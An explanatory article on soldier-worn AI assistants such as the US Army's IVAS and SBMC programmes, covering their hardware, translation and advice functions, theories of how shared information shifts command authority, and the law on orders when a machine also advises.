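# Soldier-worn AI assistants: translation, status display and advice in the chain of command

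## What soldiers would wear and how it works

Soldier-worn AI assistants are computers that soldiers wear and use through glasses, a helmet visor or an earpiece. Depending on the design, they translate speech, show maps and the positions of other troops, report on the wearer's equipment or body, or answer questions. Foot soldiers have long carried radios and night-vision goggles and, more recently, phones with digital maps. A worn assistant connects these to one display and one processor. Some companies now want to add a language model, the software behind chatbots, which produces text piece by piece in response to the text it receives.

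The US Army has pursued the idea since 2018. It began with the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset programme that it ended in 2025, and has continued with Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), for which three companies hold prototype contracts. No army has published results from using a worn assistant with a current language model in combat. Judgements about such devices rest on evidence from older headsets, laboratory work and soldiers' experience with simpler tools.

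The equipment affects authority as well as what soldiers can see. With a display, a soldier of the lowest rank can see information that once reached only officers, and an officer can use the same network to watch that soldier.

### Units, orders and the chain of command

Armies nest small units inside larger ones. In the US infantry, a sergeant leads a squad of about nine soldiers, a lieutenant leads a platoon of about 40, a captain leads a company of roughly 100 to 200, and a lieutenant colonel leads a battalion of several hundred or more. Rank gives each leader the legal authority to direct the people below them. The chain of command is the line of superiors from the private up through these leaders.

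Orders pass down this chain and reports pass up it. An order typically sets out the situation, the task, the plan for carrying it out, the supplies and the means of communication. A report on the enemy gives details such as number, activity, place and time. Over a voice radio, each leader hears a report, shortens it and repeats it to the next level, which takes time and loses detail. A digital map can skip those steps, since a symbol a squad leader enters may appear on the captain's screen before the lieutenant has passed on the report.

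Under mission command, the US Army's declared doctrine, a superior states the aim, such as keeping the enemy off a bridge until dawn, and leaves the method to the subordinate. Under detailed command, the superior prescribes the method and supervises it, down to which squad occupies which building. Despite its name, the Soldier Borne Mission Command hardware does not tie commanders to mission command. A captain who can see every squad on a map can use that view to leave the squads alone or to direct each of them.

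### The parts

IVAS is a good guide to what such a system contains. In *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, the Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), lists a display in front of the eyes, a body-worn computer that the Army called a puck, a data radio and three batteries per soldier. The headset also had a compass and two types of camera for seeing in the dark: thermal, which records the heat that objects give off, and low-light, which uses whatever faint light is present.

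Designers put the processor and batteries on the torso because weight on the head tires the neck and heat next to the face is unpleasant. The display stays on the head and is one of two types. In a see-through display, a tiny projector sends light into a transparent piece of glass or plastic in front of the eye, so that symbols appear on top of the real scene. This display can only add light, so symbols may wash out in strong sun, but the wearer still sees the world if the power fails. A digital display shows camera video on a small screen close to the eye. Symbols are then easy to draw at any brightness, but any delay or fault in the video affects everything the wearer sees through it.

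The software matters as much as the optics. IVAS ran the Tactical Assault Kit, a family of map programs. Many US soldiers already use the Android version, ATAK, on their phones. The programs show the user's position, the positions of others and any symbols people have entered.

### From a sensor to another soldier's eye

Suppose a soldier with IVAS scans a treeline at night and the rifle's thermal sight picks up a warm shape 500 metres away. The sight sends its picture over a short-range wireless link to the soldier's own equipment, and the picture appears in the headset, where so far only that soldier can see it. DOT&E describes this link as a means of passive targeting, or aiming without a laser beam that an enemy might detect.

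To share the position of an object the soldier has seen, the computer needs to work out where it is. It takes the soldier's position from satellite navigation, the direction to the object from the compass, and the distance from a rangefinder or the soldier's estimate. If the distance is *r* and the direction is an angle *θ* clockwise from north, the object lies *r* sin *θ* to the east and *r* cos *θ* to the north of the soldier. An error in direction causes a larger error in position when the object is farther away. At 500 metres, a compass error of one degree moves the object's symbol sideways by about 9 metres, and an error of five degrees moves it by about 44 metres, enough to put it in a different building.

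The soldier, or image-recognition software, then attaches a label such as "hostile vehicle". Programs in the Tactical Assault Kit family put the label and location into a short message in a standard format called Cursor on Target. The message can also include the margin of error for the coordinates, how the sender obtained them, and when the report becomes stale. Whether the recipient sees this additional information depends on how designers draw the symbol.

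The radio sends the message to the rest of the unit. In IVAS it could reach other wearers within the company. Some networks let each radio relay messages for nearby radios, so a message can get around a hill that blocks the direct path, but terrain, distance and jamming can still delay or stop it. Each computer keeps its own copy of the shared map and updates it from the messages it receives, so after a break in the network two soldiers side by side may see different maps of the same ground.

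Finally, the receiving computer draws the symbol. This is simple on a flat map. To lay the symbol over the real treeline, the computer must also estimate where the second soldier's head is and which way it points, and any error in that estimate adds to the error in the original report. The symbol may therefore look crisp but appear tens of metres from what it represents.

Soldiers have already used much of this chain in training. In August 2025 a company of the 10th Mountain Division exercised at Camp Beauregard, Louisiana, with the SBMC Surrogate, a stand-in for the future equipment. According to an Army photo caption by Montanaro (2025), in *Soldier Borne Mission Command Surrogate System C1M1 2025*, the device combined low-light and thermal sensors, 3D maps, a data radio and instant messaging, and a platoon leader used it while coordinating with squad leaders over an ordinary voice radio.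 Soldiers could share plans, video, pictures and waypoints (marked points on a route). These captions come from the office that manages the programme, so they are decent evidence of the device's features but not of how well they worked.

### From a spoken request to an answer or a drone

Entering symbols by hand takes attention and at least one free hand, so companies are interested in speech. Dave Marra, chief executive of the SBMC contractor Rivet, gave Military Times the example of a soldier telling a drone in ordinary words that there is a target over a hill, and asking it to circle there and send back video. The steps that follow describe how voice assistants that use language models commonly work, not any one company's product.

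A microphone first turns the sound into a stream of numbers. Speech-recognition software cuts the stream into slices of a few hundredths of a second and uses a neural network, trained on large amounts of recorded speech, to find the most likely words. Gunfire, engines, wind and heavy breathing make the words harder to recognize. Errors at this stage are easy to miss later because many designs pass on only the text.

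The language model receives that text along with other inputs the designers have chosen: standing instructions, the wearer's position, nearby map symbols, and a list of available drones and the commands they accept. It then generates a continuation, choosing each piece of text according to probabilities learned in training. If the soldier asked a question, the continuation is an answer, which the device displays or reads aloud. If the soldier asked for a drone, the continuation is a command in a fixed format, with fields for the drone, manoeuvre, centre coordinates, height and video recipient.

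The phrase "that hill" contains no coordinates, so the system has to infer them from a terrain map and the direction in which the soldier is looking, and there may be two hills. A careful design shows the chosen point on the display and waits for the soldier to confirm it. Conventional software can also check that the drone exists, that the location is inside a permitted area and that the soldier has the authority to use it. These software checks won't catch a well-formed command that sends the drone to the wrong hill, so the soldier has to look at the point before confirming it. Once the command goes out by radio, the drone's autopilot flies the route and the video returns along the same path as any other sensor picture.

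Controlling a drone from a headset does not require speech. At Camp Beauregard, soldiers could already use the surrogate system to assign tasks to drones, hand them over to one another and watch their live video, and Montanaro records that the company tasked reconnaissance drones during two missions there. The captions describe no spoken requests. With a language model, the software would compose the command from its interpretation of the soldier's words, instead of the soldier specifying it with buttons.

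Whether a soldier can use a model without a network depends on where it runs. A model's size is measured by its parameters, the numbers set during training. Eight billion parameters at four bits each take up 4 gigabytes, which a phone-class processor can hold. A model a hundred times larger needs 400 gigabytes and usually runs in a data centre, so a soldier can reach it only over a network. *Meta and Anduril work on mixed reality devices for the US military* (Bort, 2025) reported that Anduril, another SBMC contractor, and its partner Meta planned to use Meta's Llama model with Anduril's command software, Lattice. Meta has released Llama models for download, so a version could run on the soldier's own computer.

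### Translation, status display and advice

Worn assistants can translate, display status and give advice. These functions are easy to confuse because the same glasses may deliver all three, but they have different requirements and fail in different ways.

| Function | What it takes in | What it puts out | Need for a network link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Speech or written text in one language | Text or synthetic speech in another | None if the software runs on the body-worn computer; otherwise a link for every exchange |
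| Status display | Positions, camera pictures, equipment readings, readings from sensors on the body | Maps, symbols, video, warnings | None for the wearer's own data; a link for anyone else's |
| Advice | A question or a detected event, with maps, manuals or status data as background | A recommendation, a procedure or a proposed command | None for stored manuals and a small model; a link for fresh data or a large model |

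Losing the network affects the three functions differently. A translator that runs on the vest keeps working. A status display still provides the wearer's own position and night vision, but it shows other people at their last positions before the link broke. An adviser may be the most difficult case, because it can keep giving fluent answers based on old data.

Wearers can also check some outputs more easily than others. A soldier can often compare a map symbol with the ground, but someone who needs a translator can almost never judge the translation. A soldier who follows advice may learn whether it was sound only from the outcome, if at all.

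The boundary between status and advice is blurry in practice. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, told reporters that users want to see enemies, friends and waypoints, and also "where the safe zones are", according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025). A safe area shown in green on a map amounts to a recommendation to stand there, even though it looks like a status display. It is calculated from where enemies are, what weapons they have and what those weapons can reach. Rivet offers a milder example. Marra described glasses that show a trained mechanic the correct steps of a procedure he rarely performs. This is also advice, but someone wrote and checked it beforehand.

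### From IVAS to SBMC

The Army gave Microsoft the IVAS contract in 2018 to turn the company's HoloLens-type headset into combat equipment. The programme could cost up to about $22 billion. The headset went through several versions, and soldiers who wore them complained of weight, discomfort and nausea. In February 2025 Microsoft asked the Army to let it transfer the contract to Anduril. The Army agreed in April and that month cancelled its planned test of the latest version, IVAS 1.2. It also gave up any further testing, production or fielding of IVAS and renamed the follow-on effort SBMC.

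Actual spending stayed far below the ceiling. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the estimated cost of IVAS at $1.8 billion in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). The Army received nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions, but they do not meet soldiers' needs. The Army will store them, except for some it may use for testing.

The Army has divided its SBMC funding among several firms. In September 2025, Anduril announced a $159 million contract and Rivet announced one for $195 million. Taylor (2026) reported in *Soldier Borne Mission Command system to be developed for U.S. Army* that Elbit Systems of America followed in March 2026 with a $120.5 million contract. The three contracts total about $475 million. They pay for prototypes and do not commit the Army to equipping its infantry with the result.

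Anduril works with Meta, the chip designer Qualcomm and the equipment makers OSI and Gentex, according to GovCon Wire's *Anduril, Rivet Awarded $354M in Contracts to Develop SBMC Situational Awareness*. Its phase-one system consists of glasses, a bar of night sensors, a body-worn computer, a battery and a hand controller. The wearer uses the glasses alone by day and folds the sensor bar down over them at night. In DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (August 2026), Quay Barnett, the Anduril manager in charge of soldier equipment, said the complete display weighs about 110 grams. He also said the company had cut some operations from 21 button clicks to two, and that the wearer can clear symbols from the view at once.

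Barnett acknowledged that the folding bar is not the right answer for night use. For phase two, the government has let Anduril pursue a digital night-vision design with high-resolution screens close to the eye. Anduril estimates that the field of view will be about 70 percent larger than that of current night-vision devices, and expects the display to show the same symbols by night as by day. At night, the soldier would move from looking through glass to looking at video, the two kinds of display described above. Tests of the phase-two equipment should begin in late January or early February 2027.

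Accounts of how much equipment exists differ. In September 2025, Defense Daily's *Army Taps Anduril, Rivet For IVAS Follow-On, Luckey Sees Potential Scaled Deliveries* reported that the first prototypes were seven months away. Barnett said in August 2026 that Anduril had provided phase-one systems in the "low hundreds" and that soldiers of the 75th Ranger Regiment had tried the equipment at the company's Seattle site. Anduril then clarified that it still owned these systems and had not formally delivered them under the contract. Barnett spoke of "several hundred" systems for phase two, but a company spokesperson put the number of phase-two prototypes at 170, with hundreds in total including early production for testing.

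Rivet's product, the Hard Spec, is a pair of militarised smart glasses. Rivet has delivered its first 70 prototypes to the Army, according to Marra. It joined a consortium under Wilcox Industries to compete for the work, according to the trade blog Soldier Systems Daily. Elbit America, the latest to start, plans to combine live sensor pictures with mission data in one display, and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton will write parts of the software. L3Harris and Anduril have a fourth design, which is not part of these three contracts. They planned to show an existing Army night-vision goggle with Lattice software at an Army exercise in summer 2026, according to Munoz's *L3Harris, Anduril to unveil SBMC prototype at Project Convergence*.

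According to Barnett, who speaks for one of the competitors, the Army could choose among suppliers and order production in fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. In June 2026, GAO still described SBMC as a rapid prototyping programme that the Army was planning to begin.

So far, Anduril has only marketed its headset outside the United States. Its Australian subsidiary showed EagleEye, the helmet and display that Anduril designed around the SBMC requirements, in Canberra in November 2025. According to Majumdar's *Anduril promotes new AI-based combat helmet for Australia*, the subsidiary's chief executive, David Goodrich, suggested the product for two Australian programmes: Land 300, which covers close-combat equipment for foot soldiers, and Land 4140, which covers communications and decision-making where an enemy contests the network. For Land 4140, Goodrich proposed to begin by pooling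 data from the systems that Australian soldiers already carry. Australia had not agreed to buy the headset.

### What the Army asked for and what companies hope to add

The Army's requirement is more modest than the feature lists in reports on these products, which tend to mix requirements with private investment and ambition. Army Contracting Command's *Request for Solutions (RFS)* defines SBMC as a "day/night situational awareness and mission command platform" for soldiers on foot, at company level and below, which must remain compatible with the ATAK map software. The definition does not mention translation or advice. In an earlier, more detailed enquiry to industry, the Army asked about displays, body-worn computing, night vision, a company-level network and supporting software, as well as ways to join soldiers with machines and to prevent nausea. It described the system it wanted as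 "fight first", with training as an added benefit.

The contractors promise more than this. Luckey wants the headset to control drones and loitering munitions, which are armed drones that circle until an operator or their software picks a target, and to replace the separate screens and sights of other equipment. He has also said that nobody gets sick in Anduril's hardware except in extreme cases, such as a simulated roller coaster. He argues that nausea comes from a mismatch between what the eye sees and what the inner ear senses, and that his designs avoid it. This is a standard explanation of motion sickness, but only tests with soldiers can settle whether the headset avoids the mismatch when a soldier runs, crawls and turns in the dark. In August 2026, Anduril was still waiting for the Army's permission to publish the Rangers' comments.

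Voice control and language models are among the features that companies fund themselves. Barnett told DefenseScoop that Anduril was spending its own research money on voice activation, additional sensors and "frontier models being body worn", all of which went beyond the programme's original scope. A frontier model is one of the most capable language models of its day. Given the memory figures above, "body worn" could mean a reduced model on the vest or a connection from the vest to a large model elsewhere, and Barnett's published remarks do not make clear which. The difference matters under jamming, because a soldier would lose the connection but could still use a model on the vest.

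In the longer term, Marra wants soldiers to use Rivet to command agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out a series of steps instead of only answering a question. Eventually, he told Military Times, "an agent and a robot can task each other". At Camp Beauregard, a soldier assigned each task to the drone. Under Marra's plan, a soldier would make the first request, and software and machines could then assign tasks to each other without a person giving each order.

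## Theory: how shared information moves authority up or down

Writers on command disagree about who gains authority when soldiers and their superiors share a network. Some expect small units to coordinate themselves because they will know as much as their superiors, while others expect superiors to take over the units' decisions because they can watch the fighting live. Both wrote about digital maps and drone video, years before companies proposed adding a language model. Most of their reasoning also applies to machine advice, since it concerns who knows what and who can give orders.

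### Why authority might move down

Alberts and Hayes (2003), in *Power to the Edge*, argue that making information easy to share removes the main reason for tall hierarchies. When messages were hard to send, an army could not tell everyone everything, so it needed layers of officers to pass reports up and orders down. A network makes copying information almost effortless. Soldiers at the "edge", meaning the lowest ranks and those in contact with the enemy, can look up what they need and talk directly to neighbouring units. They can then seize opportunities that would be gone before a report went up and an order came back. Alberts and Hayes conclude that an army gains power when it gives these soldiers both information and the authority to act on it, and that it then needs fewer people in the middle.

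They illustrate the change with two corporals. Napoleon is said to have kept a corporal at headquarters to hear his draft orders, and to have sent them out only when even he could not misunderstand them. The modern corporal commands a roadblock at night as a car approaches at speed. Firing may kill innocent people and turn the district against the army, while holding fire may let a bomb through. A superior has no time to decide, so the corporal needs to know about similar incidents, the rules for opening fire and what the commander wants.

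Alberts and Hayes use the term self-synchronization for units coordinating with each other without detailed orders. They say this requires everyone to understand the commander's intent and share good information about the situation, and people at every level to be competent and to trust the information, the equipment and one another.

Their historical example is the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805. Admiral Nelson discussed his tactics with his captains in a series of meetings before the battle. Once the fight began, the captains could hardly communicate, yet they came to one another's aid and the British lost no ship. This is good evidence for the value of intent, competence and trust but weak evidence for networks, because the captains relied almost entirely on what each could see from his own deck.

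Alberts and Hayes also cite an experiment by Leavitt and Bahrami, who gave small groups a puzzle in which each member held part of the information needed. Groups that communicated through a hierarchy were fastest, but those that communicated in a circle learned faster and had better morale. That favours the circle for changing problems such as combat. However, the participants were not under fire, and no outsider could watch and overrule them.

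The argument is weakest where it moves from what a network permits to what an army will do. Alberts and Hayes concede that a well-networked force could also centralise command almost completely, and that it may want to in a crisis where one misstep could start a war. They condemn micromanagement as a failure of duty but describe no mechanism that would stop a superior from doing it. They also report that the Israeli forces considered the loose German command of the Second World War the most successful in history, yet chose a system in which the centre intervenes because they feared losing control in key engagements. The Stanford sociologist Scott, in *Organizing on the Edge*, objects that Alberts and Hayes neglect the institutions around the military and the difficulty of changing an entrenched organisation. Shared information also does not remove rivalry. Two squads that can both see the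 company's only free drone may both claim it, and someone has to decide who gets it.

### Why authority might move up

*Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) argues that commanders who can step into a fight often will. A commander answers for the result and knows his own intent better than anyone else. He used to learn of distant events too late to affect them, but live video and a direct link to the troops remove that obstacle. Many generals also look back on their days in the field as the best part of their careers and do not want to miss the action, which Singer calls the "Super Bowl" effect. Singer's opening case is a general who watched drone video for two hours, ordered a strike on a compound and chose the size of the bomb.

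The pattern is older than drones. Singer writes that during the Crimean War of the 1850s, generals in England used the new telegraph to send daily plans to the front. Defense One (2017) claims that every improvement in information technology has led to more centralised control. Nextgov (2017), which carried the same article, adds a Harvard Business School finding that chief executives became more involved in daily business between 1986 and 2006, as personal computers spread. The claim that every improvement had this effect is hard to defend, and much else changed in companies over those two decades. But according to Breaking Defense (2017), General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, admitted that "we micromanage and overly specify everything the subordinate has to do" and warned that armies lose battles that way.

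Singer accepts that intervention can help. A commander who follows events can correct a misunderstood order or drop an outdated plan. But the screen shows only part of what is happening, and because the picture feels complete, the viewer neglects whatever the camera misses. A general who does a captain's work also leaves his own undone, since no captain can do it for him. Subordinates lose time waiting for permission, and when several headquarters watch the same fight, their orders may conflict. Singer relies heavily on officers' accounts from Iraq and Afghanistan, and officers may well remember bad interventions longer than good ones.

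According to an article from the National Defense University, however, the fear of micromanagement has become exaggerated and seems to have kept senior leaders from imposing successful tactics on brigade commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan. This is an argument for firmer direction of colonels, who command brigades of several thousand soldiers, but it does not show that a captain should steer a squad.

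The two predictions conflict less than they seem to, because Alberts and Hayes describe what a force could do if its superiors chose not to intervene, while Singer describes how superiors act when nothing restrains them. Neither says much about how subordinates behave once they expect a superior to intervene.

### A model of who really decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over a decision. Aghion and Tirole had mainly companies in mind, but the distinction fits an army well. A captain has the formal authority to choose a squad's route. If only the squad leader has seen the ground, the captain will usually approve the squad leader's proposal, so the squad leader has in effect decided.

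In the model, a superior and a subordinate face several courses of action that look alike at first, though some would be disastrous. Each can put effort into finding out which is which. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and higher probabilities take more effort. If the superior knows the options, she picks the one she prefers. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes the one he prefers, and she accepts it because choosing blindly would be riskier. If neither knows, they do nothing. The superior therefore decides with probability *E*, and the subordinate in effect decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

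The subordinate's effort depends on how likely he thinks the superior is to be informed. Let *b* be the benefit to him of getting his preferred option, such as a route that tires his squad less. His knowledge affects the outcome only when the superior lacks it, so a small increase in *e* is worth (1 − *E*)*b* to him per unit. He raises *e* until the burden of raising it further would exceed that value. When *E* rises, the value shrinks and *e* falls. A squad leader who expects the captain to choose the route anyway has less reason to crawl forward and look at the ground.

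A similar calculation applies to the superior. Let *B* be the value to her of her preferred option, and let *α* be the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's choice. Extra knowledge is worth (1 − *αe*)*B* to her. She looks harder when more is at stake, when the subordinate's preferences differ more from hers, and when he is less likely to know the options. This can feed on itself, because closer watching lowers *e*, which gives her more reason to watch.

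Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, such as checks for tax fraud, where both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong and closer watching improves behaviour. A live feed may therefore make a soldier more likely to stay awake on guard but less likely to look for a better route around a hill.

### A worked example

Suppose a captain has a 0.2 probability of knowing the best option and her squad leader has a 0.6 probability. The army then gives the captain live video from the squad. Her probability rises to 0.7, while his falls to 0.4 because he expects her to decide. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones.

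| | No feed, link works | Feed, link works | No feed, link jammed | Feed, link jammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain knows (*E*) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Squad leader knows (*e*) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Squad leader in effect decides, (1 − *E*)*e* | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| At least one of them knows, 1 − (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*) | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

While the link works, the feed makes it more likely that someone knows what to do. It also cuts the squad leader's real authority to a quarter, without changing anyone's rank. When the link is jammed, the squad that the captain used to watch does worse than one she never watched. If the link works for a share *p* of the time, the feed is worth having only when 0.14*p* is greater than 0.20(1 − *p*), so the link must work more than about 59 percent of the time. It must meet that threshold during the fights that matter, when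 the enemy has most reason to jam.

The jammed case assumes that the squad leader stays at 0.4 when the link drops. He may notice the loss and start looking around, but he can't immediately make up for months with little practice at reading ground or planning a route.

The assumed fall in *e* from 0.6 to 0.4 may be too small. If the cost of effort rises with the square of *e*, a common simplification, then *e* is proportional to 1 − *E*. With the link up, *e* falls to 0.225 and the chance that someone knows is 0.77. On the same assumption, a poor feed can be worse than none. If it raises *E* only to one third, *e* falls to 0.5 and the chance that someone knows falls from 0.68 to 0.67.

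The captain's trust in the squad leader also matters. If she expects his choice to be worth half as much to her as her own (*α* = 0.5), with the table's numbers she gains from the feed whenever the link works more than about 24 percent of the time. A distrustful captain may therefore want to watch a squad over a link that a trusting captain would consider too unreliable.

### What the model leaves out

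People in the model either know the options or know that they don't. Real viewers can also be confident and wrong. According to Singer, American commanders in Afghanistan mistook al-Qaeda fighters on live video for their own troops. If the captain in the example misreads the feed and overrules the squad leader in more than one in five of the cases in which she thinks she knows, the gain disappears even with a perfect link.

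The model also covers only a single decision, so it leaves out training. A squad leader who makes few decisions this year will probably make worse ones next year, however hard he tries. In Brookings' *The Rise of the Tactical General*, Singer worries about young officers who advance without experience making tough decisions.

Trust is a fixed number in the model, but armies work to build it. Before an operation, US subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent in a confirmation briefing, and explain their own plans in a back briefing. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), a group led from the US Army Research Laboratory, argue that these briefings clear up misunderstandings and build trust in both directions. In the model's terms, they raise *α*, which gives the captain less reason to watch. Interference can undo that trust. The Marine Corps Association's *Decentralized Decision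 Making* blames technology for moving decisions several levels too high, and warns that senior officers who step into tactical matters create resentment and mistrust.

Mistrust also affects what the captain learns. In an extension of the model, subordinates withhold information when they expect their superior to use it for a decision that is bad for them. A squad leader can't easily hide from automatic position sharing, but he can leave a symbol off the map or point the camera elsewhere.

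The basic model has only one subordinate, but an infantry company has about nine rifle squads, and a captain who is watching one of them is not watching the other eight. Aghion and Tirole address this overload in another extension of the model. They find that an organization benefits from giving a superior somewhat more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise. She could break a promise not to interfere, but if she has no time to interfere, her subordinates can rely on being left alone and have a reason to show initiative.

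Some rulers want control even if it reduces initiative. *Why a Political Sensibility Is Important to Successful Military Command*, in Texas National Security Review, gives the example of an autocrat who tightly controls officers to prevent a coup. Such an army would presumably use the same headset differently from one that professes mission command.

### Who judges when prediction is cheap

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) examines how machine prediction affects human decisions. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, according to Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether a car carries a bomb. Judgement determines the best way to act given one's goals and values. As machine learning makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable, much as cheaper cars raise demand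 for fuel. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make people more important in war. They also expect armies that adopt AI to become more complex, and those armies' data and judgement to become attractive targets, according to the abstract in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022).

Suppose the corporal at the roadblock now has glasses that estimate an 80 percent chance that the car is hostile. Whether that is enough to justify firing depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. If firing on an innocent car is *k* times as bad as letting a hostile one through, firing has the lower expected harm only when the probability exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). Someone has to choose *k*, because the glasses estimate only the probability. The threshold is 50 percent for *k* = 1 and 90 percent for *k* = 9.

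The economic argument does not determine that person's rank. Some of the judgement can move up, because a headquarters can choose *k* in advance and write it into the rules for opening fire, or into the software as a warning threshold. The corporal then sees a red symbol that already reflects the headquarters' values. But the corporal may notice things that no sensor recorded, such as a child at the car window, and has only seconds to act. Superiors will probably judge what they can foresee and write down, and the soldier will judge the rest. To do this well, the soldier needs a display that shows the probability and the threshold as well as the red symbol.

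Easier prediction also changes both probabilities in Aghion and Tirole's model. It raises *e* when used on the soldier's vest and *E* when used at headquarters, where it could do so for all nine squads at once. Software that watched every feed and alerted the captain to the interesting one would relieve her overload, but it would also remove the protection that overload gave her subordinates. Madison and colleagues hope that AI will let commanders make more and better decisions, but warn that it could reduce people to supervising outputs they don't understand well enough to change.

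### Who sees, who sends and who hears the advice first

How an army configures its network largely determines whether authority moves up or down. Helmet video that goes to the captain raises *E* and pushes authority up. Positions and reports that neighbouring squads share with each other raise *e* and push authority down. The captain needs to know where her squads are to keep artillery fire away from them, but she does not need their video for that.

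If the captain may open a video feed in an emergency, the squad should be able to see when it is open. Expecting interference lowers *e*, and soldiers who cannot tell when she is watching may assume that she always is. She can teach from recordings that the company reviews after an exercise, when she can no longer overrule the squad's decisions. Restraint also has a tactical advantage, because radio traffic helps an enemy find headquarters, a lesson the think tank CEPA draws from the war in Ukraine.

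Who can send messages directly to whom matters as much as who can see what. If the captain can place a waypoint directly on a private's display, she can overrule the sergeant immediately. If her message has to pass through the lieutenant and the sergeant, it takes longer, which gives her a reason to send only important messages. Aghion and Tirole analyse a similar arrangement, in which the subordinate may act without approval and the superior can stop the action only with great difficulty. The superior then intervenes only against serious mistakes, and the subordinate has more initiative than if he needed approval first. Software could imitate this by letting the squad act by default and giving the captain a stop command for a few named cases, such as fire close to friendly troops. A captain can also earn a reputation for intervening only in important cases, but this takes many occasions,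 and company commanders often move on after a year or two.

The number of senders needs a limit too. One Marine officer told Singer that three senior commanders gave him three incompatible orders in the same operation. He picked one, so the decision ended up with him, though not in the way that advocates of mission command intend.

The effect of advice depends largely on who receives it first. If the soldier does, *e* rises and the leader receives a finished proposal. The leader will often accept it under time pressure, since in the model a superior checks less when the decision is more urgent. If the leader receives the advice first, *E* rises and the soldier receives it as an order, perhaps with no sign that it came from a machine or of its level of confidence. This matters for legal responsibility as well as for initiative.

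Sending the same advice to both the captain and the squad leader can reduce the chance that at least one of them knows, even though it looks like a fair compromise. The figure of 0.82 in the example is correct only if they find things out independently. If both rely on the same language model, they will tend to miss the same things. In the extreme case, where the squad leader knows nothing that the captain does not also know, the chance is only 0.70.

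### The sergeant between the private and the officer

A squad's sergeant has formal authority over its privates, but much of his real authority has come from knowing more than they do and from being the officer's main source of news about the squad. A worn assistant weakens both advantages by giving the private a map and an adviser and by letting the officer see the squad without asking the sergeant. Alberts and Hayes expect the middle of a hierarchy to shrink as information is shared more widely, because the middle has fewer messages to carry and interpret.

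Besides carrying messages, a sergeant decides who goes through a door first, notices who is too tired to go, and turns "hold the bridge" into separate jobs for nine people. Aghion and Tirole suggest a further reason to keep him. A superior can hand a decision to an intermediary whose interests lie between hers and those of her subordinates. She gives up less control than if she let the subordinates decide. They fare better than if she decided herself, which encourages them to cooperate and show initiative. A sergeant who shares the squad's danger and answers to the platoon leader fits this description well.

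The worked example extends to three people. Suppose the officer can overrule the sergeant, the sergeant can overrule the private, and the private, with help from his assistant, knows the best option half the time. While the officer watches, the sergeant in effect decides with probability 0.12 and the private with probability 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09. If the enemy jams the link and the assistant runs on the private's body-worn computer, these probabilities rise to 0.40 for the sergeant and 0.30 for the private. The private's advice then decides the outcome more than three times as often, and a sergeant with little recent practice in deciding has to judge whether that advice is good.

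If the assistant's advice counts as knowledge, the chance that someone knows under jamming rises from 0.40 to 0.70, which would make up for the initiative the squad has lost. This holds only if the advice is right half the time and the squad can tell when it is right. The sergeant is more likely to be able to tell if his own display shows what the assistant has told the private, and if the squad regularly trains with the link switched off.

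## Orders and responsibility when a machine also advises

A soldier wearing an AI assistant may receive conflicting guidance from the assistant and a sergeant. The soldier must then obey the sergeant, but may still be at fault for ignoring the assistant. Courts and governments developed the law on military orders for people who command other people, so applying it to an assistant takes some interpretation.

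### Orders, advice and information

Information describes the world, for example by identifying a building as a clinic. Advice recommends an action, such as holding fire, which the recipient may reject. An order obliges the recipient to act. Sergio (2026), in *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders*, describes the superior's power to give orders and the subordinate's duty to carry them out as foundations of armed forces.

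*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine, under which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and uses them to decide and lead. Software has no such authority, and although it can produce a decision, an army can't hold it to account for a bad one.

Soldiers can nevertheless take what a display shows as an order, even when nobody gave one. Suppose the sergeant tells the squad to follow the green route on their displays, and the software then detects an obstacle and redraws the route through another street. The squad will probably follow the new route, although nobody with rank chose it. If the software's suggestions look the same as the captain's waypoints, a careful soldier will treat both as orders. Where the unit's rules permit fire at anything marked hostile, a red symbol from the software meets the last condition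 for shooting, and a soldier with two seconds to decide may take it as an instruction to fire.

Designers can reduce the confusion by marking orders with their own symbol and the issuer's name, and by treating a redrawn route as advice until a leader confirms it. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed machines than in teams directed by machines. Future officers may therefore resist a machine that openly commands them, but the finding is weak evidence of how they would treat a route on a map that isn't presented as an order.

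### The sergeant orders fire on a clinic

A squad is under fire in a town. The sergeant points to a building and orders a private to shoot at it. The private's display marks the building as a clinic, but the sergeant's does not because his computer did not receive the last map update.

The law of war protects clinics from attack. A clinic can lose that protection if fighters use it to harm their enemy, for example by shooting from its roof, and an attacker should then normally give a warning first. Whether the order is lawful therefore depends on whether the building is a clinic and whether anyone is fighting from it. The marker is relevant only to whether it is a clinic, and the sergeant may know more about the fighting.

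The private starts with a duty to obey. Maurer (2026) explains in *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law* that US military law presumes an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate disobeys it at his own peril. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. The official manual for military trials states this presumption for orders from commissioned officers, but the military code also punishes soldiers for disobeying other lawful orders they have a duty to obey, which would include the sergeant's.

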